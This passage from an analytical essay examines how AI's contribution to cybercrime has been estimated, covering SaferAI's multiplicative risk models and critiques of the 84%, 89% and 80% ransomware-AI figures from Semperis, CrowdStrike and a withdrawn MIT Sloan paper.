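The research group SaferAI attempted such a forecast. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, victim and method, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. To take invented figures, if 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success does 200,000 dollars of damage, losses come to 20 million dollars a year.

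The team first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the previous two or three years. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they split it into steps that must all work and multiplied the chances for each step. Small improvements at every step can therefore raise the overall chance a lot. If an attack has five steps that each work 70 per cent of the time, it succeeds 17 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 80 per cent raises the attack's success rate to 33 per cent.

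Next they estimated how much AI would raise each quantity. No data connect a model's test scores to the number of ransomware gangs, so they relied on experts. The experts looked at tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (real flaws from companies' bug bounty programmes), and estimated what attackers could do with a model able to solve each task.

The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required about 50 estimates from each person. They gave a best guess and a range for each estimate, discussed their differences and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

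A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them, which gave a spread of possible yearly losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, average losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. None of the four quantities drove the increase in every scenario. AI also didn't consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse, so the results don't settle that part of the debate. For ransomware, the number of gangs attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones barely changed, as expected from the profit threshold.

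Multiplying four uncertain quantities makes the total very uncertain. In the invented example, an expert who thinks AI raises each quantity by 10 per cent estimates a total of 29 million dollars a year, while one who thinks it raises each by 60 per cent estimates 131 million. The second total is more than four times the first, although neither expert expects any single quantity to double.

The real estimates differed by more than that. In the one scenario that both groups covered, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups largely agreed on each step's chance of success, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Either the estimates for the eight scenarios that rely on Claude's answers are too low or the human experts' estimates are too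 high, and there is no outside data to settle which. The human estimates had problems too, as when one expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm was lower with 2025's AI than without it. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts predicted that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average. This second part of the drop comes from the estimation method rather than from any effect of AI on crime.

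The models assume that criminals can use all of an AI system's capabilities, and they leave out new defences. Both choices raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and hope that critics will identify the particular numbers they disagree with.

### Three headline percentages

The best-known figures come from surveys and companies' own counts, and most of them measure only whether attackers used AI. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), put the AI-driven share of ransomware attacks at about four fifths. In February 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported an 89 per cent rise in AI-enabled attacks during 2025. In October 2026 CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks,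 new report finds* publicised a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for companies' login systems.

| Figure | Sample | What counted as AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations with at least one successful ransomware attack | Any attack that "weaponized AI in some way" |
| 89% rise | Activity of 281 groups in 2025 | "AI-enabled" attacks |
| 80.83% | 2,811 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024 | Every incident linked to a group labelled as an AI user |

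In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, 40 per cent of respondents said they were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack, and 44 per cent said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. The headline figure of 84 per cent may be the sum of these two. If so, more than half of it concerns attacks on the victims' AI, which a criminal can carry out by hand.

The CBS story also applies the 84 per cent to attacks in its headline but to victims in its first sentence. These shares can differ because many victims are attacked more than once; Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, reports that 69 per cent of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If 100 organisations each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them reported that AI played a part in one of the three, AI would have affected 84 per cent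 of victims but only 28 per cent of attacks.

The sample leaves out every organisation that stopped its attackers, and it may be unusual in other ways. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents said their organisation had paid a ransom, about twice the share in Chainalysis's figures for 2025. It is also unclear how respondents could tell that AI was involved, as it is for the fraud victims who complained to the FBI.

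Other evidence suggests that AI had not changed ransomware much. Sophos (2026) examined 661 cases its staff had handled up to October 2025 and concluded that AI was adding "scale and noise but not yet replacing attackers". A month after the CBS story, Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI described the previous few years of ransomware as stagnant and expected the big change in the coming year (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). This doesn't contradict the survey, because gangs could use AI in most attacks and still attack the same way as before.

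CrowdStrike's 89 per cent is a growth rate, and news reports gave it without a starting point, so it could describe a rise from 10 attacks to about 19 or from 10,000 to 18,900. Reports also differ over what rose. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, refers to the number of attacks, while Dudley-Nicholson, in *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online*, refers to "threats", which is less precise.

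Some of the growth in attacks with AI could come from existing criminals adopting a new tool. The security company Malwarebytes found that ransomware attacks rose by only 8 per cent in 2025 and that intrusions run by hand still dominated, according to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026). Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks in one year used AI. If attacks with AI then rose by 89 per cent and all attacks by 8 per cent, 189 of 1,080 attacks would use AI, and attacks without AI would fall from 900 to 891. The total would grow by 80, less than the 89 extra attacks with AI, and some or all of those 80 might have happened anyway. The 8 per cent is uncertain, since the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50 per cent in the same year.

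CrowdStrike also reported that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another part of a network, down from 48 minutes in 2024. Dudley-Nicholson attributes the drop to AI. AI may well have helped, but ordinary automation could also explain both the drop and the access brokers' faster hand-offs.

In one of CrowdStrike's own cases, a criminal who didn't understand cryptography had AI write ransomware. CrowdStrike's researchers found flaws in it and defeated it, and the criminal was never paid. This presumably counts as an AI-enabled attack, although the criminal would have done better renting competent ransomware from a supplier.

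### How one paper reached 80 per cent

Siegel and colleagues labelled certain gangs as AI-enabled and counted all of their attacks, without checking each of the 2,811 incidents for signs of AI. Their table lists eight gangs, beginning with LockBit (815 incidents), RansomHub (548) and Akira (314), whose totals add up to 2,272, the number of attacks the paper links to AI. If a LockBit affiliate bought a password and ran rented ransomware without using AI, that attack still counted as AI-enabled.

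The evidence for the labels was weak too. For four of the gangs, the table cites advisories from CISA. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, notes that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mention AI. Those four gangs account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks. If those attacks are not counted as AI-powered, the share falls from 81 per cent to 20 per cent, even if the other four gangs used AI in every attack. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that ran on fixed instructions.

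Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. Before the criticism began, Sivesind (2025) had already restated the claim more strongly in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, writing that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". MIT Sloan took the paper down at the end of October 2025 and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

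The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, the paper's best-known critic, argued that firms that investigate break-ins still name stolen credentials and unpatched devices as the usual causes. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as adding that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His first point is well supported, but it doesn't establish the second, because an intruder who used a stolen password may also have used a model to steal it or to write the ransom note. The paper, since withdrawn, gave no good reason to believe that AI was behind 80 per cent of attacks, and the true share remains unknown.

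### The missing year without AI

Even a perfect count of attacks that used AI would not measure uplift, because it would not show how many of them would have happened without AI. Suppose 1,000 ransomware attacks happen in a year and investigators prove that criminals used AI in 840. If all 840 would have happened anyway, AI added no attacks, though it may have saved the criminals time. If none of the 840 would have happened, AI raised the total from 160 to 1,000.

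Asking victims doesn't solve this problem. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65 per cent of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective. They may be right, but none of them saw how the same gang would have done without AI.

SaferAI's baseline is the most explicit attempt to describe a world without AI, and it is estimated from older crime figures. Those figures become less useful as a baseline as they age, because things other than AI also change. Since 2022, victims have become much less willing to pay and organisations have fallen further behind on patching. A simple comparison of 2026 with 2022 would attribute the effects of both changes to AI.

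Comparing gangs that use AI with gangs that don't has the same problem as Chainalysis's comparison of scam operations, in which the larger operations may simply have been more likely to buy AI tools. The comparison will also get harder to make, because few gangs without AI are left if nearly every group now uses it for something, as Google's John Hultquist assumes.

Records of the same criminals before and after they started using AI would be more useful, especially if they listed hours worked, attempts made and ransoms received. Police sometimes seize a gang's servers, so such records may exist. The 8,257 messages that SOCRadar found on the ransomware affiliates' server come close, but they cover only the affiliates' work with AI. Nobody has published matching records from before the affiliates started using it.
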